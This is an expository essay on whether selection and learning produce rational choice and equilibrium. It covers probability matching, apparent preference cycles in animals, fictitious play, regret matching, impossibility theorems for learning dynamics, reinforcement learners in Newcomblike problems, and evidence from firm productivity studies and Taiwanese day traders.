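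Exact matching is best only when the wrong choice is nearly fatal. If the wrong choice yields half an offspring on average, the optimal probability of choosing A rises to 85 per cent, and if it yields 1, always choosing A is best. Brennan and Lo suggest that such differences in offspring could explain why experiments find matching inconsistently. Their model shows that selection could produce matching, but the laboratory evidence doesn't establish that it did. Organisms in the model choose once, whereas experimental subjects guess repeatedly, with little at stake.

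Selection favours matching only if the organisms also share the same risk. If A is instead right for each organism independently with probability 0.75, the type that always chooses A grows 2.25-fold in a large population, compared with 1.875-fold for matchers, and takes over.

Brennan and Lo describe matching under shared risk as suboptimal for the individual but optimal for the population. That description depends on counting an individual's offspring without regard to how many others there are. They mention a different measure, proposed by the biologist Alan Grafen, that reflects the growth rate of survivors. Dividing each organism's offspring by the population average shows the effect of such a change. In a population of matchers, that average is 2.25 when A is right and 0.75 when B is right. An organism that chooses A then has an expected score of 0.75 · 3/2.25 = 1, and one that chooses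 B has 0.25 · 3/0.75 = 1, so neither gives anything up. If 90 per cent of the population chose A instead, the expected score would be 0.83 for A and 2.5 for B. Matchers therefore maximize an expected value on this measure. This seems the better description, since selection works on shares of the population.

*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) concludes that competition eliminates rational agents because they are rational. In one example, passengers choose between a well-maintained ferry and a leaking one. All the rational passengers board the good ferry, while irrational passengers board either. If the good ferry sinks, every rational passenger drowns, but some irrational ones survive on the other. In Kuhle's model this choice recurs forever, so the rational type eventually dies out with probability 1, while some members of every type that mixes its choices survive. He also finds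 that investors who all hold the same well-diversified portfolio fail together in a severe crash, while a few who put everything into one random asset survive.

The result holds only if there are unlimited irrational agents or a supply of births. Suppose the better choice is right 90 per cent of the time, and a population starts with 1,000 rational agents and 1,000 coin-tossers and has no births. After 20 rounds, there is a 12 per cent chance that all the rational agents are alive, and less than one chance in a thousand that any coin-tosser is. With births, the argument becomes much the same as Brennan and Lo's. Kuhle's rational agents also care only about their own survival, whereas an agent that cared about its lineage would have a reason to randomize.

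### Choices that look inconsistent

The biologists Alasdair Houston and John McNamara, with several colleagues, have shown that an animal can maximize its fitness and still appear to have inconsistent preferences. In a 2014 paper, McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston explain that this can happen when the food available now indicates what will be available soon.

Suppose a seed gives 4 units of energy and takes 1 minute to eat, a beetle gives 7 and takes 2, and a nut gives 9 and takes 3. Time spent eating is time lost for later foraging, which pays more in some places than in others. The value of a food is its energy minus what the animal could have gained elsewhere in that time:

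| Foods on offer | Later foraging, per minute | Value of each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed or beetle | 3.5 | 0.5 or 0 | Seed |
| Beetle or nut | 2.5 | 2 or 1.5 | Beetle |
| Nut or seed | 1 | 6 or 3 | Nut |

The animal prefers seeds to beetles, beetles to nuts and nuts to seeds, yet each choice gives it the most energy in total. A common reply is that the observer has described the options wrongly, because a seed found where food is plentiful is a different option from a seed found where food is scarce. Once the description includes later foraging, the cycle disappears.

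That reply is right about this animal, but an observer who is free to redescribe the options can make any behaviour look consistent. The reply carries more weight when someone tests it. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports experiments in which adding an inferior third option changed how starlings chose between the other two. The effect appeared only when the birds' energy reserves differed between the two situations.

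Other animals' choices are consistent without any redescription. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that males ranked females from different genetic lines in a single consistent order, and that choosing by this order gave them more offspring. By contrast, *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* suggests that some apparently irrational choices by monkeys may be adaptive, but leaves the effect of these biases on fitness to future research.

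### What philosophers have made of it

Daniel Dennett argued that we understand animals and people by assuming they will do what is rational given their beliefs and desires. He thought evolution helped explain why this works, because creatures with mostly false beliefs or mostly foolish plans would have tended to die out. He also argued, without relying on evolution, that if a creature's behaviour made no sense given its supposed beliefs, we would have no grounds for attributing those beliefs to it.

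Stephen Stich attacked the evolutionary argument in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). Evolution does not always produce the best design, since chance can spread a harmful gene and the best variant may never arise. People may also learn their ways of reasoning from their culture. Stich's other main objection is that the fittest way of forming beliefs need not be the most accurate. Suppose that 5 per cent of one kind of mushroom are deadly, and that a meal is worth 10 and death −1,000. Eating one has an expected value of 0.95 · 10 − 0.05 · 1,000 = −40.5, so it is best to avoid them all. An animal that believes they are all deadly therefore does as well as one that knows the true figure. It may do better if the simpler belief takes less brainpower. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* points out that attention, memory and planning use biological resources.

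The mushroom example is a stronger objection to the claim that selection favours accurate beliefs than to the claim that it favours rational action, because both animals leave the mushrooms alone. Their behaviour would differ if the harm from eating a bad mushroom fell to 100, because the expected value of eating a mushroom would then be 4.5. The animal with accurate beliefs could adjust at once, so Dennett's expectation is more plausible for creatures whose circumstances often change.

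In *The Evolution of Reason* (2001), William Cooper tried to derive rationality directly from biology. He started from models of population growth and asked which patterns of choice would resist invasion by others. For some populations, these patterns satisfy the usual axioms of decision theory, so an observer can assign the organism probabilities and utilities. Cooper then treated deductive logic as a special case of this theory of choice. But he had also worked on "adaptive coin-flipping", the random choice that selection can favour when organisms share risks. He concluded that the classical axioms fail for populations in such environments, and that the right logic therefore depends on the kind of population. A more modest conclusion is that the axioms fail when applied to an organism's own number of offspring, which may be the wrong quantity for it to maximize.

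Brian Skyrms questioned the elimination theorem's assumption that all types face the same opponents. Relatives often live near each other, so sharers may meet sharers more often than they would by chance. In the food game, suppose each organism meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Sharers then grow faster than grabbers by 8r − 4 percentage points, so sharing takes over if r is above one half, even though it is strictly dominated. Skyrms compared this with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent judges an act by how likely each outcome is given that the agent performs it. Critics of Jeffrey's theory consider it a mistake to share merely because sharing is evidence that one's partner will share. Selection can favour sharing even when it has no influence on the partner, because a sharer's offspring benefit from the partners it actually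 meets.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha asks when biologists may treat an organism as an agent with a goal. His main condition is unity of purpose, which means that the organism's evolved traits must work together towards one overall goal. Most organisms come close to this, but parts of an organism can have conflicting evolutionary interests. Some genes in mice and fruit flies pass to more than 90 per cent of a male's offspring instead of the usual half, often reducing his fertility. Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among designs. The latter is riskier because selection has no foresight and can lower the growth rate of a whole population, as in the case of the sharers and grabbers.

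## Whether learning brings players to equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, every player makes a best response to correct beliefs about the others (Fudenberg and Levine 2009, *Learning and Equilibrium*). Inherited strategies often fail to reach one, but players who learn can watch their opponents and adjust. Economists have therefore often defended equilibrium by arguing that players who meet repeatedly will eventually reach it. Whether they do depends on the game, how they learn, and whether equilibrium is judged by their play in each round or only by their long-run average.

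### Responding to the record

The oldest learning rule in game theory is fictitious play. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and plays the best response to them. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if two players do this in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies converge to equilibrium.

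Suppose two players open rock-paper-scissors with rock and change actions only when another looks strictly better. Each now expects rock, so both play paper. After three rounds of paper, scissors looks better, and they play it six times. Nine rounds of rock follow, then twelve of paper, with each run three rounds longer than the last. The runs grow much more slowly than the total number of rounds, so each action's share tends to one third, as Robinson's theorem implies. But by round 10,000 both players are repeating the same action more than 240 times in a row, so anyone who noticed could win almost every round.

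Outside zero-sum games, even the averages may never settle. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a game like the following. An imitator and a trendsetter each wear red, blue or green every day. The imitator scores 1 if the colours match. The trendsetter scores 1 by wearing blue when the imitator wears red, green when the imitator wears blue, or red when the imitator wears green. Otherwise, each player scores 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each colour with probability one third.

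If the imitator starts in red and the trendsetter in blue, under fictitious play they cycle through the colours forever, with the imitator always following. The runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 days, and later ones each last about 47 per cent longer than the one before. The latest complete run always makes up about 32 per cent of all play so far, so the averages keep moving. Each day one of the players wins, so together they earn 1 a day, more than the equilibrium average of two thirds.

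### Players who reason about each other

Fictitious play uses a crude model of the opponent. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) considered players with much richer beliefs. Each player starts with a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies for the whole repeated game, including how the opponent will react to events, and updates it with Bayes' rule. Each then chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff, giving later rounds less weight. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if both players' initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategy the opponent is actually using (a "grain of truth"), the players learn to predict each other, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

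Even a small initial probability on the opponent's true strategy is enough to limit a player's forecasting errors. If that probability is 0.01, the total relative entropy of the player's forecasts is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, on average. When the opponent has two actions, each forecast that misses the true probability of an action by 10 percentage points or more adds at least 0.02 to this total. The player can therefore expect to make at most about 230 such errors, however long the game lasts.

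An equilibrium of the repeated game can differ from an equilibrium of a single round. In the earlier pricing game, two bakeries could each charge the high price until the other charges the low one, then charge the low price forever. This is an equilibrium if each values tomorrow's profit at least half as much as today's. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will approach.

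It is harder to explain how players' beliefs come to contain a grain of truth. Suppose A and B play matching pennies, where A wins if the coins match and B wins if they don't. Each believes the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Given almost any estimate of that probability, the best response is to play one side with certainty. So neither player behaves in the way the other thinks possible, and neither belief contains a grain of truth.

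More sophisticated beliefs have the same problem. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that in many repeated games, players who optimize with sufficiently open-minded beliefs each choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. In matching pennies, whatever definite plan A follows, B has a counter-plan that wins every round by working out A's next move and doing the opposite. If A's plan is the best response to A's beliefs, those beliefs must rule out the counter-plan so firmly that A could never learn to predict it. The counter-plan is no more complicated than A's own plan, so a player who takes seriously every plan up to some level of complexity has to respond with a plan above that level.

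For instance, suppose each player believes that the other looks back at most five rounds. To take advantage of this, each must study the whole history to work out which five-round plan the other is using, so both look back more than five rounds and both beliefs are wrong.

The working-paper version, Nachbar (1996), proves that the conflict arises in repeated games where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, provided that the players are sufficiently impatient. In many of these games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, it arises however patient they are. The theorem implies that open-mindedness alone cannot guarantee that learning succeeds. Learning can still succeed, since players who happen to start in equilibrium predict each other perfectly. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extends the result to a wider set of conditions on beliefs.

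Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only the strategies an optimizing opponent would use, not every strategy in some broad set. Under the weaker requirement, rational players can learn to play an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. The reply seems right for games where the players want to understand each other, but matching pennies is harder because each player gains from being unpredictable.

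*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012 manuscript, first published in 2001) makes no assumption about the form of the players' beliefs. Before play starts, a small random amount is added to each payoff in a game such as matching pennies, and each player sees only their own payoffs. If B's forecast leads B to choose heads for certain, then A, who wins by matching, will predict heads and play it if A forecasts well. B should have predicted this and chosen tails. Two short-sighted players can therefore both forecast well only if they randomize.

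A rational player randomizes only when two actions have equal expected payoffs. For B, this might require believing that A will play heads with probability exactly 0.4975. Only finitely many histories are possible after ten rounds, so B's forecast can take only finitely many values. The payoffs were drawn from a continuous range, so the chance that they make B exactly indifferent at one of these values is zero. Most of Foster and Young's proof extends this argument to players who care about the future.

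Their theorem covers small random changes to any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria use every action. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to Nash equilibrium. The theorem applies to every learning rule that uses only observed actions, as long as the players are perfectly rational. The long-run frequencies of actions can still converge, as they do under fictitious play in matching pennies, so an outside observer could see average behaviour that looks like equilibrium while the players continue to mispredict each other.

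### Learning from regret

Players who don't try to predict one another avoid this conflict. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, give the exact form of their rule, regret matching. A player who used action j in the last round does the following:

1. For each other action k, work out the total earnings if k had replaced j every time the player used j in the past, with everyone else's actions unchanged.
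2. Subtract actual total earnings and divide by the number of rounds so far. If the result is negative, count it as zero. This is the regret for having played j instead of k.
3. Switch to k with a probability equal to that regret divided by μ, a fixed number large enough that the switching probabilities always add up to less than 1.
4. Otherwise, play j again.

Change the two bakeries' profits so that a price war leaves both with nothing:

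| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A charges low | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A has charged low in four of the first ten rounds, including the last, and B also charged low in three of those four. A earned 7 in those four rounds and would have earned 12 by charging high. Averaged over all ten rounds, the regret is 5/10 = 0.5. With μ set to 10, A switches to the high price with probability 0.05 and otherwise charges low again.

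When everyone follows this rule, long-run play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In this pricing game, suppose a referee picks one of the three outcomes other than a price war at random and privately tells each bakery its price. If A hears "high", B is equally likely to charge high or low, so A earns an average of 4 by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. If A hears "low", B is charging high, so A earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. B faces the same choice, so neither has a reason to disobey, and each averages 5. No Nash equilibrium gives both bakeries more than 4.67, which is what each averages when both independently charge high two thirds of the time.

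Regret matching can lead players to correlated equilibrium without a referee to recommend actions. A player's average regret for playing j instead of k equals what the player would gain by switching to k whenever a referee who drew from the record of past play recommended j. If all such regrets disappear, the record is a correlated equilibrium. The players' shared history coordinates them, so their actions need not become independent, as they would have to in a Nash equilibrium. The frequencies of play may keep moving within or around the set of correlated equilibria without approaching any one of them. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, adapt the rule for players who see only their own past payoffs and don't know that they are in a game.

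Multiplicative weights, another simple rule, offers a guarantee that holds whatever the other players do. The player starts with equal weights on all actions and chooses each with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player multiplies every action's weight by exp(η · payoff), using the payoff that the action would have earned. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, average regret against the best fixed action over T rounds is at most

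ln(n)/(ηT) + η/8.

The first term reflects regret from not knowing at the start which action is best, and the second reflects regret from overreacting to recent payoffs. For 3 actions and 10,000 rounds, the best value of η is about 0.03. Each term is then about 0.0037, so average regret is below about 0.0074 a round.

If both players in a two-player zero-sum game keep their regret that low, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than about 0.015 a round by deviating. Low regret guarantees much less in other games. Suppose the imitator and the trendsetter spend equal time on each of the six combinations in their cycle. Each earns 0.5 a day, while any fixed colour would have earned one third. If the imitator also spends 0.1 a day on a useless accessory, it still earns 0.4 a day and has no regret against any fixed colour, even though it chooses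 a strictly dominated action every day. Regret matching would correct this mistake, because it compares wearing red with the accessory to wearing red without it.

A player with no regret against fixed actions can still miss opportunities. Suppose B alternates between heads and tails in matching pennies while A always plays heads. A has no such regret, because always playing tails would have done no better, but A could have won every round by alternating too.

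### Orbits and spirals

The replicator dynamics, which described growing and shrinking types in a population, can also describe a learner who gradually shifts towards actions that do better than average. They are the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. Let two players start with the same probabilities in rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. They then always have the same probabilities, and the payoff to rock is

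U(rock) = ½ · (1 + x(scissors) − x(paper)).

The average payoff is always ½, and the payoffs of the three actions add up to 3/2. The logarithm of each action's probability grows at a rate equal to that action's payoff minus ½. These three rates add up to zero, so the sum of the logarithms is constant, and so is the product of the probabilities. Play therefore follows a closed orbit around the equilibrium. If the players start with 50 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors, each probability keeps swinging between 19 and 50 per cent.

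After a full orbit, each logarithm returns to its starting value, so each action's average payoff over the orbit is ½. For rock, this means scissors and paper have the same average probability. The same calculation for paper shows that all three averages are one third. The time average is therefore exactly the Nash equilibrium, although the players never reach it.

Multiplicative weights changes the probabilities in discrete steps, which push play away from equilibrium. Each update multiplies the weights, then divides them by their total to make the probabilities sum to 1. Because an average of exponentials is larger than the exponential of the average, the division reduces the product of the probabilities by more than the multiplication increases it. That product is largest at equilibrium, where each probability is one third, so play spirals outward as the product falls. With η = 0.2, play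 circles the equilibrium about once every 109 rounds, and a small distance from equilibrium doubles roughly every 420 rounds. With the smaller η used for the regret guarantee, the distance grows by about 44 per cent over the 10,000 rounds, while average regret stays below 0.0074.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, cite proofs that strong guarantees about average play can hold even if day-to-day play diverges, repeats or is chaotic. In chaotic play, tiny differences at the start lead to completely different paths. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that some learning rules can be chaotic even when each of two players has only two actions.

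### Not knowing what others want

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, trace such failures to missing information. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's adjustments can depend on everyone's current behaviour and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. Fictitious play, the replicator dynamics and multiplicative weights are all uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium. The proof does not assume that the rule is rational or improves anyone's payoff.

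One of their examples has three players in a circle. Each chooses left or right and wants to differ from the next player. If every success pays 1, the only equilibrium is for all three to choose left half the time. If one of player 3's payoffs rises to 1.04, player 1 must choose left about 51 per cent of the time to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two stay at 50 per cent.

A rule that works in both games must leave player 1 at rest at 51 per cent in the second game. Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so the rule must also leave player 1 at rest there in the first game, where 51 per cent is wrong. The same argument applies to every player and every small deviation, so no player corrects their own deviations. The growth rates of small disturbances around the equilibrium therefore add up to zero, but the equilibrium is stable only if they are all negative.

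The theorem is about rules that work across a family of games. In a zero-sum game, players can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own, so uncoupled rules can reach equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can also do so in two-player potential games, where a single function gives what either player gains by changing strategy, and in games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding dominated strategies. They add that uncoupled rules can lead to correlated equilibrium in every game. In their view, some coordination must come from either the learning rule or the definition of equilibrium.

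Players who randomize can do better. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) study rules with random moves. Milionis and colleagues report that some of these rules also fail, but that one converges to approximate Nash equilibria. Such rules work partly by searching, with dissatisfied players trying something at random while satisfied players stay put. With 20 players and two actions each, there are 1,048,576 combinations, so a purely random search for one particular equilibrium takes about a million rounds on average, and each additional player doubles that number.

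### Rules that use everyone's payoffs

Learning rules can fail to reach equilibrium even when they use everyone's payoffs. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers rules that can use all the information in the game. The only requirements are that play changes continuously and deterministically, and that it stays put once it is at an equilibrium. The paper gives a game with two players and three actions each in which no such rule converges to the set of Nash equilibria.

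The equilibria of this game form a closed loop in the space of possible strategies. Milionis and colleagues say that a rule converges if some quantity falls along every path outside equilibrium and has the same value at every equilibrium. Such a rule would continuously shrink the whole space onto the loop, which is impossible because the loop has a hole through it and the space has no holes.

Their definition of convergence is strict enough to exclude some processes that converge in the ordinary sense. Suppose every point on a disc drifts straight upward until it reaches the rim, where it stops. This process converges in the ordinary sense, but small nudges could carry a point round the rim from the top to the bottom and then slightly inside, from where it would drift back to the top. The definition excludes the process because no quantity could fall throughout that loop and still return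 to its starting value.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, stress how much this matters. Choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game. The 2023 theorem therefore rules out convergence that is robust to small disturbances, not convergence in the ordinary sense. The theorem also relies on a degenerate game, one with a numerical coincidence that almost any small change in the payoffs would remove. In nondegenerate games, the same rule satisfies even the strict definition.

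The impossibility still partly holds when players need only reach an approximate equilibrium. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the 2022 preprint finds that the loop keeps its hole even after adding every point from which no player could gain more than about 0.09. The result then extends to a range of similar games, including nondegenerate ones. But this version requires the rule to treat every approximate equilibrium as a final state, which is a strong requirement because a player who can still gain 0.05 might reasonably move.

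Moving straight towards an equilibrium requires knowing where one is, and finding one can be extremely hard. PPAD is the class of problems that can be converted into finding a Nash equilibrium, and P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that PPAD contains problems outside P. If so, no efficient method finds an equilibrium, or even a close enough approximation, in every two-player game. This also limits learning, because a computer can simulate the players. If each learning step is easy to compute, the number of steps needed to reach equilibrium must in some games grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the game.

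Players might still reach equilibrium through steps that are easy to compute, but only after an astronomical number of them. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule with such steps always reached equilibrium, P would equal PPAD, which computer scientists consider unlikely. They prove this for the rule that moves straight toward an equilibrium. One step of that rule defines a line containing the equilibrium, and they show how to find any equilibrium on a line efficiently, so computing a single step would be enough to find it. For any other rule with an easily computed measure of progress, they derive a different consequence that computer scientists also consider unlikely. The general conjecture remained open in their paper, and they give reasons to think that the usual methods of proof cannot settle it.

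*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes predicting the behaviour that learning actually leads to, instead of Nash equilibrium. Chain recurrent sets contain points to which play can return with arbitrarily small nudges, as on the rim of the disc. Every continuous learning rule converges to such a set. This prediction is weaker than Nash equilibrium because the set can be very large. For the replicator dynamics in rock-paper-scissors, it includes every possible mixture.

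### How often learning settles

An impossibility theorem can be proved with a single game in which learning fails to reach equilibrium, so researchers have also drawn games at random to see how common such failures are. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer 2011, a preprint of work published in 2013) studied two players who have many possible moves and learn from experience. It found a large range of conditions in which play does not settle. Depending on how the players learn and how closely their interests align, play may approach a single resting point, approach one of very many, or become chaotic.

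*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) uses a simpler test, in which two players take turns making the best response to each other's last move. They end up either at a pure equilibrium, where neither player randomizes, or in a cycle. The paper finds that cycles become dominant as games get more complicated and more competitive. It also finds that the presence of cycles predicts that six learning algorithms, which have some support from experiments with people, will fail to converge.

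Exact calculations for two extreme cases show how large the effect is. In one, all payoffs are independent random numbers. In the other, the game is zero-sum:

| Actions per player | Independent payoffs: games with at least one cycle | Zero-sum: games with no pure equilibrium, so only cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 24% | 70% |
| 10 | 61% | 99.99% |
| 50 | 90% | almost 100% |

A cycle does not always prevent convergence, since some starting points may still lead to an equilibrium. In zero-sum games, the averages of fictitious play converge. The table therefore describes day-to-day play rather than these averages, and the case for expecting day-to-day play to reach equilibrium in complicated competitive games looks weak.

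Adding players can make convergence less or more likely, depending on the learning rule. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extends the earlier work and finds that the range of conditions in which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. But *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) finds that the order of moves can also matter. If players make best responses in a fixed rotation, the fraction of games in which they reach a pure equilibrium falls towards zero as games get larger. If the next player to move is chosen at random, they reach one in almost every large game that has one. When payoffs are independent, about 63 per cent of games with many players have a pure equilibrium.

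Random order helps players escape from cycles. In a fixed rotation, the same position always leads to the same next move, so a cycle repeats forever. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that in most large games with a pure equilibrium, some sequence of best responses leads there from every other position. Players who sometimes repeat their last action and sometimes make a best response will eventually follow such a sequence by chance. The paper contrasts this with a 2006 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that no simple rule is certain to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Among games with a pure equilibrium, those where this mix of repeating and best-responding fails become rare as the number of players grows. The result doesn't help in games with no pure equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors or the three-player circle that Hart and Mas-Colell used in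 2003.

### Rewards that depend on the learner's own policy

A single learner can face similar problems if its environment responds to its policy, meaning its current probabilities of choosing each action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners whose rewards depend on both their action and their policy. These learners estimate the value of each action from past rewards and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which uses only actions that are best given how the environment responds to that policy.

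Their paper's name comes from Newcomb's problem, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes. An agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a learner faces this choice repeatedly and takes only the opaque box with probability p. The predictor knows p but not the individual choice, and fills the box with the same probability. Taking one box then earns 1,000,000p dollars on average, and taking both earns 1,000,000p + 1,000. Because taking both earns more at any given p, the learner does it more and more often. This lowers p until the learner earns about 1,000 dollars a round instead of a million. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement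 Learning* (2021) notes that in a formal version of the problem, the best strategy is clearly to take one box. The learner misses this strategy because it compares actions under its current policy rather than whole policies. If the predictor could foresee each individual choice, taking one box would earn more on average and the learner would learn to do so.

In other environments such a learner may never settle. Suppose a street trader can work at either of two corners and earns 10 a day, or nothing if an inspector is at the same corner. The inspector knows the trader's habits and chooses each corner with the same probability as the trader does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each corner with equal probability, which earns 5 a day on average. But a learner that goes to its favourite corner 95 per cent of the time earns an average of 0.5 on the days it goes there and 9.5 on the days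 it tries the other. It therefore changes its favourite, the inspector follows, and the cycle repeats. The learner averages 0.95 a day whichever corner it favours.

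## What firms, traders and laboratory markets show

Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) surveys evidence that factories in the same industry get very different amounts of output from the same inputs. If competition quickly removed inefficient firms, the amounts would be similar. The usual measure is total factor productivity, output divided by a weighted combination of labour, capital and materials. In narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile with the same measured inputs. In China and India the average ratio is above 5. Fox and Smeets found a mean of 3.27 across eight Danish industries.

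Some of this gap is probably not real. Productivity here means output not explained by the measured inputs, so a plant with unusually skilled workers looks more efficient than it is. A wide gap also doesn't prove that firms fail to maximize profit, since a baker with an old oven may be making the best use of it.

Productivity gaps between particular plants shrink over time. Syverson reports that a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its log productivity advantage from one year to the next. At 70 percent, a productivity ratio of 1.92 between two plants shrinks to about 1.58 after a year and 1.25 after three. But for the spread across the industry to stay the same at that rate, new differences must supply about half of its variance every year, so competition has to keep removing differences as new ones appear.

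Selection does operate in these industries. More productive plants are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied.

### What the surviving firms are good at

Most of these studies measure output by revenue, because few surveys record quantities. Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves per worker and sells them for 2 each, while another makes 80 and sells them for 2.75 because its customers are loyal. Revenue per worker is 200 at the first and 220 at the second, so the less efficient bakery looks more productive. If the first one closes, an economist with only revenue data will wrongly conclude that competition removed the less efficient firm.

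In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) avoided this problem by studying US industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Efficient producers tend to charge less, so their revenue understates their advantage. Efficiency and strong demand each help a firm survive, and Foster and colleagues conclude that earlier work understated both effects by mixing them together. Markets select for profitability, which depends on demand as well as efficiency.

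Studies of management practices test more directly whether firms forgo profits. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and scored how the firms monitored production, set targets and rewarded staff. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, but a long tail of firms were very badly managed.

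Bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that passed control to the eldest son. In the 2006 working paper, Bloom and Van Reenen calculated that competition and family ownership together account for about half of the tail of badly managed firms. This is a correlation, but it fits the selection argument, because a family that passes down control by birth can protect a poor manager from being replaced.

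In later work, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that older firms are better managed on average and vary less in management quality. This pattern could arise because badly managed firms close or because managers learn. Bloom and his colleagues also estimate that management accounts for about 30 per cent of productivity differences between firms in the same country.

The clearest evidence of unclaimed profit comes from a randomized trial that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran with Indian textile firms. According to a 2017 policy paper from PEDL, a programme that funds research on firms in low-income countries, the consulting cost about $250,000 per firm, and a typical firm's profits rose by $325,000 in the first year. The firms had been operating without the practices the consultants introduced, many of which were standard elsewhere. Whatever their owners knew or believed, the firms had not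 been maximizing profit.

### Day traders in Taiwan

Financial markets should be a better setting for the selection argument, because traders get results every day and can leave at any time. In *Learning Fast or Slow*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2018) used every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006 to study people who bought and sold the same share on the same day. There were almost 140,000 of these day traders in an average month. On average, they lost 0.07 per cent a day before costs and 0.239 per cent after commissions and tax. As a group, they lost money after costs in all 15 years.

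Many day traders quit. Among people who had day traded on at least ten days, 44 per cent were still doing it a year later, 24 per cent after two years and 15 per cent after three. Those with heavy losses quit sooner. Traders who had lost between 0.85 and 0.90 per cent a day quit at 1.72 times the rate of those who had roughly broken even.

Most of these rapid exits had little to do with performance. Among traders with at least 50 days of experience, about 4.7 per cent of those with past losses stopped trading in a given month and stayed away for at least a year, compared with 3.6 per cent of those with past profits. If a group began with equal numbers of each and these rates never changed, about 6 per cent of the losers and 11 per cent of the winners would remain after five years, or only about two winners for every loser.

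The traders differed in skill. *The cross-section of speculator skill*, a 2014 paper by four of the same authors, ranked day traders by their returns in one year and followed them into the next. The top 500 then earned 0.379 per cent a day after fees, while the bottom-ranked traders lost 0.289 per cent. But fewer than 1 per cent of day traders could reliably make a profit. In an average month, only 9 per cent of traders with 400 or more days of experience had made money over their trading career.

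### Why losers stay common when every loser leaves

Barber and colleagues give an example with much stricter selection. Each year, 21 people start trading. Twenty are unskilled, lose $1 and quit after a year. The other is skilled, earns $1 a year for ten years and then retires. From the tenth year on, the market has 20 unskilled traders and 10 skilled ones, so two thirds of traders lose money each year even though every unskilled trader quits after one year.

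The number of traders of each kind is the number who arrive each year multiplied by the number of years they stay. If the unskilled took three years to quit, they would make up 86 per cent of the market. Their share would fall to 10 per cent only if they quit after about 20 days. Faster learning helps, but errors will still be common if enough new unskilled traders arrive.

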